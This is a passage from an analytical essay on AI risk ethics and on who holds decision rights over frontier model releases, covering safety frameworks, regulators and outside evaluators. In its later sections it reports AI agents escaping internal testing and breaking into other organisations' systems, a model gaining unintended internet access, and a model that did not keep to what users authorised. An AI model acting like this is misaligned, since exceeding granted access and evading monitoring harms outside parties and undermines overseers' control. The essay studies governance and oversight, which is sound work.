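Whether that limit is enough depends on how arbitrary power is defined. Under Lovett's definition, an effective rule makes power less arbitrary no matter who made the rule. Maheshwari and Nyholm follow Philip Pettit, for whom power is arbitrary when the people subject to it do not control its use. The directive constrained Anthropic but gave the dentist no control over either Anthropic or the government. An American dentist can at least vote in US elections, but a dentist in Portugal can't.

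If the premises hold, the dentist has a complaint even if nobody ever breaks in. Some philosophers find this odd. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) sets out Stephen Perry's argument that a risk is not itself a harm. Suppose a workplace toxin makes a quarter of the men exposed to it ill. In a deterministic world, each man either has the traits that will make him ill or lacks them, and the 25% describes the group, so a man who lacks the traits has lost nothing. Perry still thinks that imposing a risk can infringe someone's rights. Maheshwari and Nyholm can also accept that risks are not harms, because they think the wrong lies in a relationship where one party decides how safe the other will be.

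They are less clear about how serious the wrong is. At one point they write that domination is likely to make a risk impermissible whatever its benefits. Later, in reply to the objection that someone throwing a frisbee in a park would also count as dominating the people nearby, they treat domination as one reason against a risk, which benefits can outweigh. The second version is easier to defend, and it means that finding domination on a map is a reason to look for ways to limit the developer's power but doesn't settle whether the release was wrong.

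The underlying idea is also disputed. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) addresses a challenge from Niko Kolodny, who is sympathetic to republicanism but doubts that freedom from domination should play such a large role in determining what the state owes its citizens. If Kolodny is right, the dentist's complaint may need a different explanation, but the analyst would still want to record that the dentist had no control.

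### Objections and replies

A developer could reply that elected governments already represent the people who are exposed. This is the most serious objection, because nobody can hold a referendum on every model update, and a legislature can set rules that individual dentists could never negotiate. When a government can restrict a release and does so, the developer's power is less arbitrary. But representation can fail. Maheshwari and Nyholm point out that the Arizona tests had official approval, and that the interests of the state and the companies usually inform such decisions more than those of the people at risk. Frontier models also cross borders, and no government represents everyone whom a release exposes. The objection therefore has to be checked for each group, by asking which government acts for its members and what that government could have done before the release.

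Another reply is that unhappy users can leave. This is a good answer for a subscriber who writes birthday speeches, and it is part of why robotaxi passengers are not dominated. It doesn't help bystanders, who have no subscription to cancel. Even customers can leave only if they know about the change, have an alternative and have time to switch to it. Maheshwari and Nyholm describe contractors who sent janitors to clean offices without telling them that people with COVID-19 had been there. One janitor said she would have stayed at home had she known. Even those who did find out could lose their jobs by refusing.

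Cryptocurrency services offer a close parallel to the AI company's updates, because their users also need time to leave before a change takes effect. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) used Hansson's method to study rollups, services that process transactions in batches outside the main Ethereum network to save fees. In a snapshot of 129 projects, about 86% allowed operators to change the software instantly, without giving users time to withdraw their money first. In about half, operators could freeze withdrawals. These figures describe what operators can do, and most may never abuse that power. Still, the freedom to leave doesn't protect users from a change that takes effect before they can act on it. A hospital whose chatbot switches to a new model overnight has the same problem, and its patients are more exposed because they also have to wait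 for the hospital to act.

Experts may decide better than the people at risk. A security researcher can judge far better than a dentist whether a model will help criminals break into servers, and a vote would be a poor way to settle that. But Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that experts have been wrong before, and that a rational decision-maker allows for this. When experts put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10,000, the chance that they have misunderstood the problem may be larger than that.

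Experts also have no special authority to decide what to do with the number. Knowing that an update will miss six more urgent cases a year does not settle whether shorter conversations are worth it, or whether 500 patients should carry most of the risk. Douglas and colleagues mention the "professional ethnocentrism" of engineers, who tend to put objective measures of risk above the public's view of it. In frontier AI, many of the best-informed experts also work for the developer, and an analyst should note that in the experts' row.

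The last objection is that if imposing a risk without consent is wrong, nearly everything is forbidden. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of work on pathogens, gives the example of driving down a street without asking the residents. Steigleder agrees that an unqualified right against risk is implausible, and proposes a right not to be exposed to risks of relevant harm without sufficient reasons. He also separates risks into two kinds. The first kind should not be banned in general, because a ban would restrict people's freedom too much. Generally permitting the second kind would do too much damage to the well-being of those affected, so whoever imposes such a risk needs to justify it. Letting people use a model to write letters plausibly belongs with the first kind, and releasing one that gives real help with making a pathogen belongs with the second.

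Hansson argues that everyone has a provisional right not to be exposed to risk, which gives way only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving can pass this test because most people endangered by cars also use roads, ambulances and deliveries. Maheshwari and Nyholm add that the system must not involve domination. Together, these conditions require that the people exposed benefit from the system and that somebody can check those who run it, but they don't require everyone's consent.

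Frontier AI does less well than driving on both counts. The dentist may benefit from a medicine that a model helped to find, and developers could argue that the whole system benefits everyone. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". A medicine that nobody has found yet should not justify the risk of a break-in next month, but if the dentist already saves two hours a week with software built on the same model, that can count as a benefit.

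### How much each party has at stake

The map needs some measure of how much each party gains or is exposed. In the "exposed" column, the man with chest pain gets the same yes as an insurer's member who pays 20 cents more a year. Under "gains", a patient who saves three minutes gets the same yes as a company that saves millions.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows one way to grade stakes. Experts rated how vulnerable seven kinds of party are to different AI risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). They judged AI users and affected members of the public the most vulnerable, and the companies that supply computing power and data the least. The study defines vulnerability as a combination of exposure, meaning how much a party's people, operations and assets interact with or depend on AI, and sensitivity, meaning how much the party would be harmed if the risk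 occurred. A party can be high on one and low on the other. A bank may use AI everywhere and absorb a loss easily, while a pensioner who encounters it once, in a fraudulent phone call, may lose her savings. The ratings are opinions about broad groups, so they can suggest where to look but cannot establish how vulnerable each party is to a particular release.

*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* describes how professional risk analysts often multiply the probability of a bad event by its severity. The resulting number is easy to rank, but it can make very different situations look the same. A certain loss of $100 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 million both come to $100. Most households can manage the first loss, but the second would ruin nearly all of the few that suffered it. The analyst should therefore keep severity and likelihood in separate columns.

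Some harms cannot be expressed as numbers. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* proposes a table of the risks that remain for each group after safeguards, but treats how to measure psychological harm, loss of privacy and exclusion as an open research question. For these harms, a table entry such as "a stranger could read their medical history" is more useful than a score of 3.7.

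The table needs a separate column for each party's ability to leave, because this affects how much power others have over it. Maheshwari and Nyholm treat domination as a matter of degree. In their account, it grows with the number and importance of the choices that the powerful party can interfere with, and shrinks when the weaker party has reliable, effective and accessible safeguards. For each row, the analyst can record what leaving would involve and what the party would lose by doing so.

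With invented figures, the update to the hospital's chatbot looks like this:

| Party | Roles | Size of stake | Likelihood in a year | Ability to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Decides, gains | $3 million saved | Nearly certain | Can bring back the old model |
| Patients writing in a second language | Gain, exposed | A few minutes saved; possible death or disability from late treatment | Time saved: nearly certain. Extra missed urgent case: 1 in 100 | Can ring a nurse, if they know they should |
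| Other patients | Gain, exposed | The same | Time saved: nearly certain. Extra missed urgent case: 1 in 9,500 | Can ring a nurse, if they know they should |
| Members of the health insurer | Exposed | 20 cents | Nearly certain | Can change insurer, at far more trouble than 20 cents is worth |

Both groups of patients have the same roles, but the first faces about 95 times the risk of the second. Few real maps will have figures this exact, so an entry for a frontier model might give a range, such as "between 1 in 50 and 1 in 5,000", along with who made the estimate and whether they work for a party that gains.

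## Decision rights inside an AI developer

In the hospital example, the AI company has a single row marked "Decides, gains", but the people who make the company's decisions may disagree. Perhaps a product manager wanted the cheaper model, a safety researcher asked for another month of tests, and the chief executive sided with the product manager after reading a one-page summary. Patients who want the old model back would need to know which of the three can restore it.

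### Splitting up a decision

In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen divided a decision into four steps: proposing a course of action (initiation), choosing whether it goes ahead (ratification), carrying it out (implementation), and measuring the results and rewarding or penalising the people responsible (monitoring). They called initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control".

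Fama and Jensen studied people who make decisions without bearing the financial consequences. A manager who spends shareholders' money on a bad project loses little of her own. Fama and Jensen argued that large companies limit this problem partly by giving management (proposing and carrying out decisions) and control (approving and monitoring them) to different people. If a product manager at an AI company proposes an update to a medical model, approves it and reads the complaints afterwards, she has a strong reason to count the savings on computing and little reason to look for heart attacks the model missed.

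This separation mainly protects a company's owners. A board might carefully examine an update's effect on profits without considering its effect on patients who write in a second language. An analyst should therefore check whether anyone who ratifies or monitors decisions has a duty to people outside the company.

The right to stop a decision and the right to reverse it need separate entries, because different people can hold them. A night engineer may be able to switch off the new chatbot model while only the head of product can bring back the old one. Nobody can reverse the publication of a model's weights, so only the right to stop applies to that decision.

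Many organisations record such roles in a RACI chart, which marks people as responsible (they do the work), accountable (they answer for it and usually sign it off), consulted (they give advice beforehand) or informed (they hear about it). For the update, the engineers might be responsible, the head of product accountable, the safety team consulted and the hospital informed. Once the roles are written down, people can quickly spot a task that nobody owns or that two managers each think is theirs.

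A safety team counts as "consulted" on the chart whether the head of product always follows its advice or ignores it. The chart has no letter for the authority to stop or reverse a decision, and patients don't appear on it unless someone gives them a role.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a leader has the formal right to choose a project, and a subordinate can recommend one. Each may or may not learn enough to tell good projects from bad ones.

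If the leader is informed, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, she accepts his recommendation, provided their interests are close enough that his choice is better for her than doing nothing. If neither is informed, they do nothing, because some projects are so bad that choosing blindly would be a mistake.

Let *E* be the chance that the leader is informed and *e* the chance that the subordinate is. The leader makes the real decision with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. Suppose a chief executive formally decides every release but studies only one in five closely, so *E* is 0.2, and her staff understand nine in ten, so *e* is 0.9. She makes the real decision in 20% of cases, her staff make it in 72%, and nothing happens in the remaining 8%.

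The head of the company could study every release herself. But in the model, staff who expect her to overrule them have less reason to investigate, so closer control can leave the company less informed.

The model fits a frontier developer worst in the last 8% of cases. In Aghion and Tirole's model, nothing happens when nobody is informed. But a developer with a launch date and a competitor about to release may go ahead by default, even if nobody understands what is being released. For each decision on the map, the analyst should record what happens if nobody objects.

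### Rights in the published frameworks

Most of what outsiders know about decision rights at developers comes from safety frameworks, the published rules that link a model's dangerous capabilities to safeguards and approvals. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve companies that published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and includes risk governance among four areas for scoring the frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists accountability and conditions for halting development among the features these policies share in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

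The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, divides decision rights fairly clearly. Staff test a model and report on its capabilities and safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review those decisions, and the board can reverse them.

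The advisory group has little independence. Company leaders appoint its members for one-year terms, choose its chair, and can make decisions without the group. Under the framework, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". However, it makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. This power could matter more than its advice, because a model outside the framework needs no recommendation from the group.

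The formal authority of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee grew in October 2025. When OpenAI reorganised its business arm, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release even if the risk thresholds would allow it. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, declined to tell the Associated Press that November whether the committee had ever halted a release.

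OpenAI's decision rights for models covered by the framework are roughly as follows. Entries marked "inferred" follow from the chief executive's general right to decide, because the framework has no specific procedure for them.

| Decision | Advises | Approves | Checks | Can stop or reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Monitoring staff, board committee | Safety, security and research teams pause suspicious activity; board can reverse |
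| Release | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board committee | Board committee can halt; board can reverse |
| Access tiers | Safety Advisory Group, which can propose narrower access | Chief executive or delegate | Board committee | Board |
| Weaker safeguards after a rival's release | Safety Advisory Group (inferred) | Chief executive or delegate (inferred) | Board committee | Board |
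| Withdrawal | Safety Advisory Group (inferred) | Chief executive or delegate (inferred) | Board committee | Board |

The table applies to fewer decisions than it seems to, because OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. An update that misses an additional six urgent cases a year in one hospital falls far below that threshold. The framework doesn't cover decisions about such an update unless the update also raises one of the tracked dangers, so an outsider can't tell from the framework who makes them.

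When a developer changes which risks its safety framework covers, it also changes who reviews them. In April 2025 OpenAI moved the risk of AI persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework and into its rules for model behaviour and product use. OpenAI can still address persuasion under those rules, but the framework no longer requires the company's Safety Advisory Group to assess it before a release.

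In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices match new laws in California and the European Union. The company called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The newer framework covers models deployed externally and some internal cases where a model might get around human oversight.

In August the company announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release. The post adds that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations. The 2025 framework gave the group a part in every deployment it covered, so the newer wording would allow some reviews to take place without the group.

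Anthropic's main document on these decisions is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2.2 (May 2025), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, then told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The officer was a company executive, and requiring a second person's approval is an added check only if that person can refuse without risking their job.

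The Trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who can elect directors, eventually a majority of the board. In April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy gave the Trust the power to ask for outside review of the company's Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its deployed models, and to approve the reviewers. It also requires that the Trust receive regular briefings (Anthropic, 2026).

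These powers belong to the monitoring step. They let the Trust find out more than before, but they don't let it approve or stop a release. Its greatest power is indirect, since the directors it selects can replace the chief executive. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Google DeepMind spreads approval across committees. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework has "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the response when a model approaches a dangerous capability, and names three councils as examples. A September 2025 revision extended safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that can do advanced AI research. Outsiders cannot tell from the framework which council would approve a particular model. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 is even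 vaguer, with "a leadership team" choosing between more tests, more safeguards and release.

### When a rival is less careful

Several frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards if its competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower safeguards in a risk area if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

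If a rival's model refuses 60% of requests for help with serious cyberattacks and OpenAI's refuses 95%, the last condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 61%. The decision then depends on OpenAI's own judgement of whether the drop adds to the overall risk. A lower refusal rate may not help criminals who can already use the rival's model, but it would help those who can't get access to that model a good deal.

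Google DeepMind says in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Meta sets its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so another company's release can lower the danger attributed to Meta's model.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under version 3.0 of its policy, Semafor reported, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3.1 then clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. That freedom protects people exposed to the risks much less than a duty to pause would, because Anthropic breaks no rule if it decides not to pause.

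The argument for these clauses is that one developer's restraint may protect nobody if the same help is available elsewhere, and may cause it to lose the market to a less careful company. This is reasonable for a single release, but across an industry it gives the least careful developer influence over everyone else's safeguards. The analyst should therefore give that developer a row, even though it holds no decision right.

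### Practice against paper

One of the clearest known breaches of an approval rule predates most of these frameworks. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before release. In June 2024, Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, but after the article appeared, it confirmed that some Bing tests had included results from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

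The joint board had formal authority over the test, but Microsoft ran the search engine and could start the test without the board's approval. It remains unclear who at Microsoft gave the go-ahead. The case doesn't show how often developers skip their own approvals, since outsiders learned of it only because a former employee spoke and a reporter followed up.

The Hugging Face incident of 2026 exposed a failure of monitoring at OpenAI. The company's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the company had underestimated the model that escaped and had not been monitoring it. Somebody at OpenAI surely had the right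 to stop the agents in May, but that right was useless until someone knew there was a reason to stop them.

The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The team's status matters on Aghion and Tirole's account, because an advisory group that gets less information loses real authority even if its formal powers stay the same.

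#### The August pause

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra, an upcoming model, as the reasons. On 7 August the company had determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the higher of OpenAI's two danger levels. Fortune (2026) called the pause the first time that OpenAI had paused part of its AI development over safety.

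Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI would halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update. Some Astra training and testing continued under OpenAI's strictest security controls, while many other Astra workloads stayed paused. Continuing that work complied with the framework only if those controls met a Critical standard, and OpenAI decides whether they did.

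OpenAI's announcement attributes the pause to "we" throughout. Under the framework, Sam Altman, as chief executive, or his delegate would have made the final decision. The announcement doesn't mention what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether anyone argued against the pause, or whether the board committee asked for it.

OpenAI has given its safety, security and research teams a new right to stop activity. Its monitoring system alerts them when it finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a strong design, because the default is to stop and the people on duty don't need a chief executive's permission. But OpenAI estimates that monitoring models as they run takes about 20% as much computing as the models themselves, which gives managers a constant reason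 to want less monitoring.

#### The September halt and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September a research model in training got limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company later built Control Room, a system that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. Control Room removes a technical obstacle, but someone must still have the right to give the instruction and be willing to use it.

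InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the halt hurt its competitive position and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and described that decision as independent of any safety incidents. Both reports of the OpenAI halt attribute it to the company as a whole.

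By late September, OpenAI had also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that didn't keep reliably enough to what users had authorised. In its November post, OpenAI cites this as an example of holding a model back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Under the framework, the chief executive decides whether to release or withhold a model. But the weakness OpenAI described isn't itself one of the three dangers the framework tracks, which are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The problem may have come up when the Safety Advisory Group examined the model's safeguards, or product managers may have settled the matter before then.

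What we can conclude from the episode depends on how the decision was made. If the advisory group advised against release and Altman agreed, it would be good evidence that the formal process can stop a commercially valuable model. If Altman decided alone because a faulty product would embarrass the company, it would be evidence only about his own judgment. The outcome for users was the same either way, but people exposed to the next model need to know which happened to judge whether that model will be held back.

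On 28 September, OpenAI proposed moving the approval step earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This would help with harms that can happen during training, as they did at Hugging Face, because a decision about release would come too late to prevent them.

California has sued OpenAI over the incidents. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company's internal culture puts growth and fast development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages, which may show who made which decisions.

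### What employees can do

OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. They can also report suspected breaches of the framework. Anthropic expanded its reporting channels in February 2026 and gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might break the Responsible Scaling Policy. These rights let employees get information and make complaints that can lead to a review, but they don't give an engineer the authority to stop a release.

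Employees have more real authority than these rules suggest, because a frontier developer can't easily replace them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its formal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees had no right to choose the chief executive, but more than 700 of roughly 770 threatened to leave, and they got him reinstated within five days.

That episode is a poor guide to what employees could do for outsiders. They acted together on a question that affected their own jobs and shares, and restored the leader the board had tried to remove. A group that wanted to delay a profitable model would be asking colleagues to give up money to benefit strangers, and would probably get fewer signatures.

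In July 2026, employees tried to influence the speed of development through a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A letter gives its signatories no right to approve or stop anything, but it can show leaders how many of their staff are worried, and it makes it harder for them to claim later that nobody warned them. OpenAI described its August pause as "pacing model development", but the shared word "pacing" doesn't show that the letter had any effect. The company gave its own incident and Astra's capabilities as its reasons.

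Individuals can also leave, or criticise the company from within. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe two cases from Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September 2026 and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that stress-tests the company's safety methods, stayed and said publicly that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligent systems under control. Resigning attracts attention but gives up the influence over internal decisions that staff keep by staying, although outsiders can rarely see whether that influence changes anything.

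### Who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues published *Who Can Say No?* in October 2026, after the summer's incidents. They define control as the effective capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. These people and institutions must also answer for failing to use that capacity when they should have.

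By this definition, a safety team that can only send warnings has no control, and a board that can reverse a release has none if it hears about the problem a month after criminals have used the model. The paper also separates technical control (whether anyone can stop the system) from institutional control (whether someone has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it). OpenAI's 35-second switch is an example of technical control, while the duty to pause after 30 minutes of doubt is an attempt at institutional control.

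The paper asks developers, governments, investors and companies that use AI to answer three questions in public:

1. Which people inside the organisation can refuse, and who is answerable for a decision to go ahead?
2. Which outsiders check the decision, and what power do they have if they object to it?
3. What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An acceptable answer names a person with defined authority and gives the date on which the arrangement began or will begin. It includes a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It also describes a stop mechanism that somebody has used, or has tested under independent observation, or states that neither has happened.

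OpenAI's August announcement fails the test because it names no decision-maker. It is fairly good on dates and describes a stop that the company used. It also gives numbers, but the 20% is the company's own estimate, and none of the figures shows how many decisions changed after someone objected. The board committee's power to halt a release has a known holder and start date, but Kolter refused to discuss its use, so the last part of the test remains unanswered.

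Rosenbacke and colleagues want a record of every consequential decision, started before anyone acts. It would include who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they argued, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. An independent supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary naming the decision-maker. Only the supervisor would know who the challengers were, so that a junior employee could object safely.

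For GPT-6.1 Astra, such a record would show whether the advisory group, the product staff or someone else raised the objection. It would also need to cover the earlier choices that led to the planned release.

AI agents get their own entry because they can keep carrying out an instruction after the person who gave it has changed jobs. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line statement of its purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. In the hospital, an agent that rebooks missed appointments would stop on its expiry date unless a named manager renewed it.

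The proposal would take little effort to try. A developer could publish a table of who holds each power and who can override them, and the table need not reveal anything about its models. But there is no evidence yet that such records make AI releases safer, and the paper acknowledges that the theories it draws on don't establish that its measures will work. Three of its four authors disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review.

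The most natural worry about a register is that it produces scapegoats. After a disaster, a company could blame and dismiss the person named on the form without changing the bonuses and deadlines that pushed everyone towards release. Staff who foresaw this would avoid signing or choose whatever was easiest to defend. The paper acknowledges this danger with the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing very sick patients.

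They reply that naming a person keeps responsibility for a decision from being lost in committees, and that it shouldn't make that person answer for the whole institution's failure. The record also includes the evidence, the objections and the wider chain of responsibility. The named person has to be senior. A later review should judge how they made the decision, including whether they disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. Someone who decided carefully but was unlucky can then use the record in their defence.

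This answers much, but not all, of the objection, as Rosenbacke and colleagues admit. Their reviews begin after a serious bad outcome or a credible sign that the process failed, so reviewers will often know the outcome, which makes earlier warnings look more obvious than they were. Seniority doesn't guarantee real authority either. A vice-president who signs because the chief executive has already promised investors a launch date has only a formal right to refuse, so the record should also show who set that date.

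## Decision rights held outside the developer

In the United States and the European Union, a developer can release a frontier model without anyone's permission. China is stricter, and since 2023 has required companies to file details of many public chatbots with the internet regulator and complete a security assessment. Outsiders in the United States and the European Union can ask questions, attach conditions to money or equipment, or punish the developer afterwards, but very few can stop a release.

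### Governments

The European Commission has the broadest written powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

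European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). This would mean cutting off European customers if the model runs on the developer's own computers, but a recall would leave existing copies in use if anyone can download the model's weights.

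So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It can send a simple request for information or demand the information by formal decision. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests on 24 August, titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that nobody had disclosed which form of request the two companies received.

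On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. The Commission's power to recall a model therefore depends on what the companies' own monitoring detects or what journalists find out.

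The Commission said only that it had sent these requests and was assessing the replies, though some outlets called the requests an investigation. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that formal proceedings might open in December or be delayed until January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. It gives no official the power to approve or block a release, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework. This makes a voluntary promise partly enforceable. However, the penalty is small for a company that expects to earn $50 million from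 a release, and the developer can rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, dropped that ban and largely follows California's approach of disclosure and incident reports. Neither state has created a licence for frontier models.

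State officials can also go to court. ITPro reports that California's lawsuit against OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A judge can sometimes order a defendant to change its conduct, not only to pay, but lawsuits usually start after the harm and can take years.

The US federal government can act much faster, as it showed by issuing its directive on Fable 5 three days after the launch. It is the only outside party that has recently caused a developer to withdraw a frontier model worldwide.

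### When the harm is in another country

OpenAI was testing its agents internally when they attacked Hugging Face, so the Commission's legal authority over the incident is disputed. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Some lawyers therefore think the Act doesn't cover the incident. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official disagreed, saying the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

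That reading would close part of the gap, but only after a test agent had escaped. A European company whose servers an agent might attack would get no protection beforehand, and OpenAI or Anthropic could challenge the reading in court.

The effects of a public release can also reach places where the developer sells nothing. Suppose the European Commission made a developer withdraw a model from the EU market because it helped criminals break into old servers. A Portuguese hospital using the model would lose its chatbot, but a Portuguese dentist with an old server would be little safer, because criminals outside the EU could still use the model to attack the practice. Restricting a market mainly protects the people who use the product there, whereas bystanders need the developer to change the model or its safeguards everywhere. A fine based on worldwide turnover may help the dentist more than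 a recall, because it gives the developer a reason to make those changes.

Enforcing the law against a foreign company also carries political risks. Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American businesses, and Newsit reports that formal investigations could increase tensions with the United States. Smaller countries have less bargaining power than the EU. OpenAI's agents also hacked an Australian government website. Australian officials can investigate the hack, but they would probably need American help to force changes to a test in California.

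For each exposed group, the analyst should record which government can give orders to the developer and which government represents the group. If the developer is American, the US government does both for an American dentist. A Portuguese dentist is represented by the EU, which can give the developer only limited orders, while the US government has more power over the developer but is not accountable to her.

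### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, on a permanent basis. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise. Evaluators had usually tested particular models or reviewed documents that companies chose to share. Working inside a company would let them watch training, talk to staff and notice problems nobody had thought to ask them about.

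Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive employee-level access. The six team members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can challenge a redaction publicly without revealing what it covers, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

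SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that evaluates Anthropic, has the lowest of three tiers of access. Evaluators at this tier examine a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, for its evaluation, and the two companies already had a business partnership. A group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

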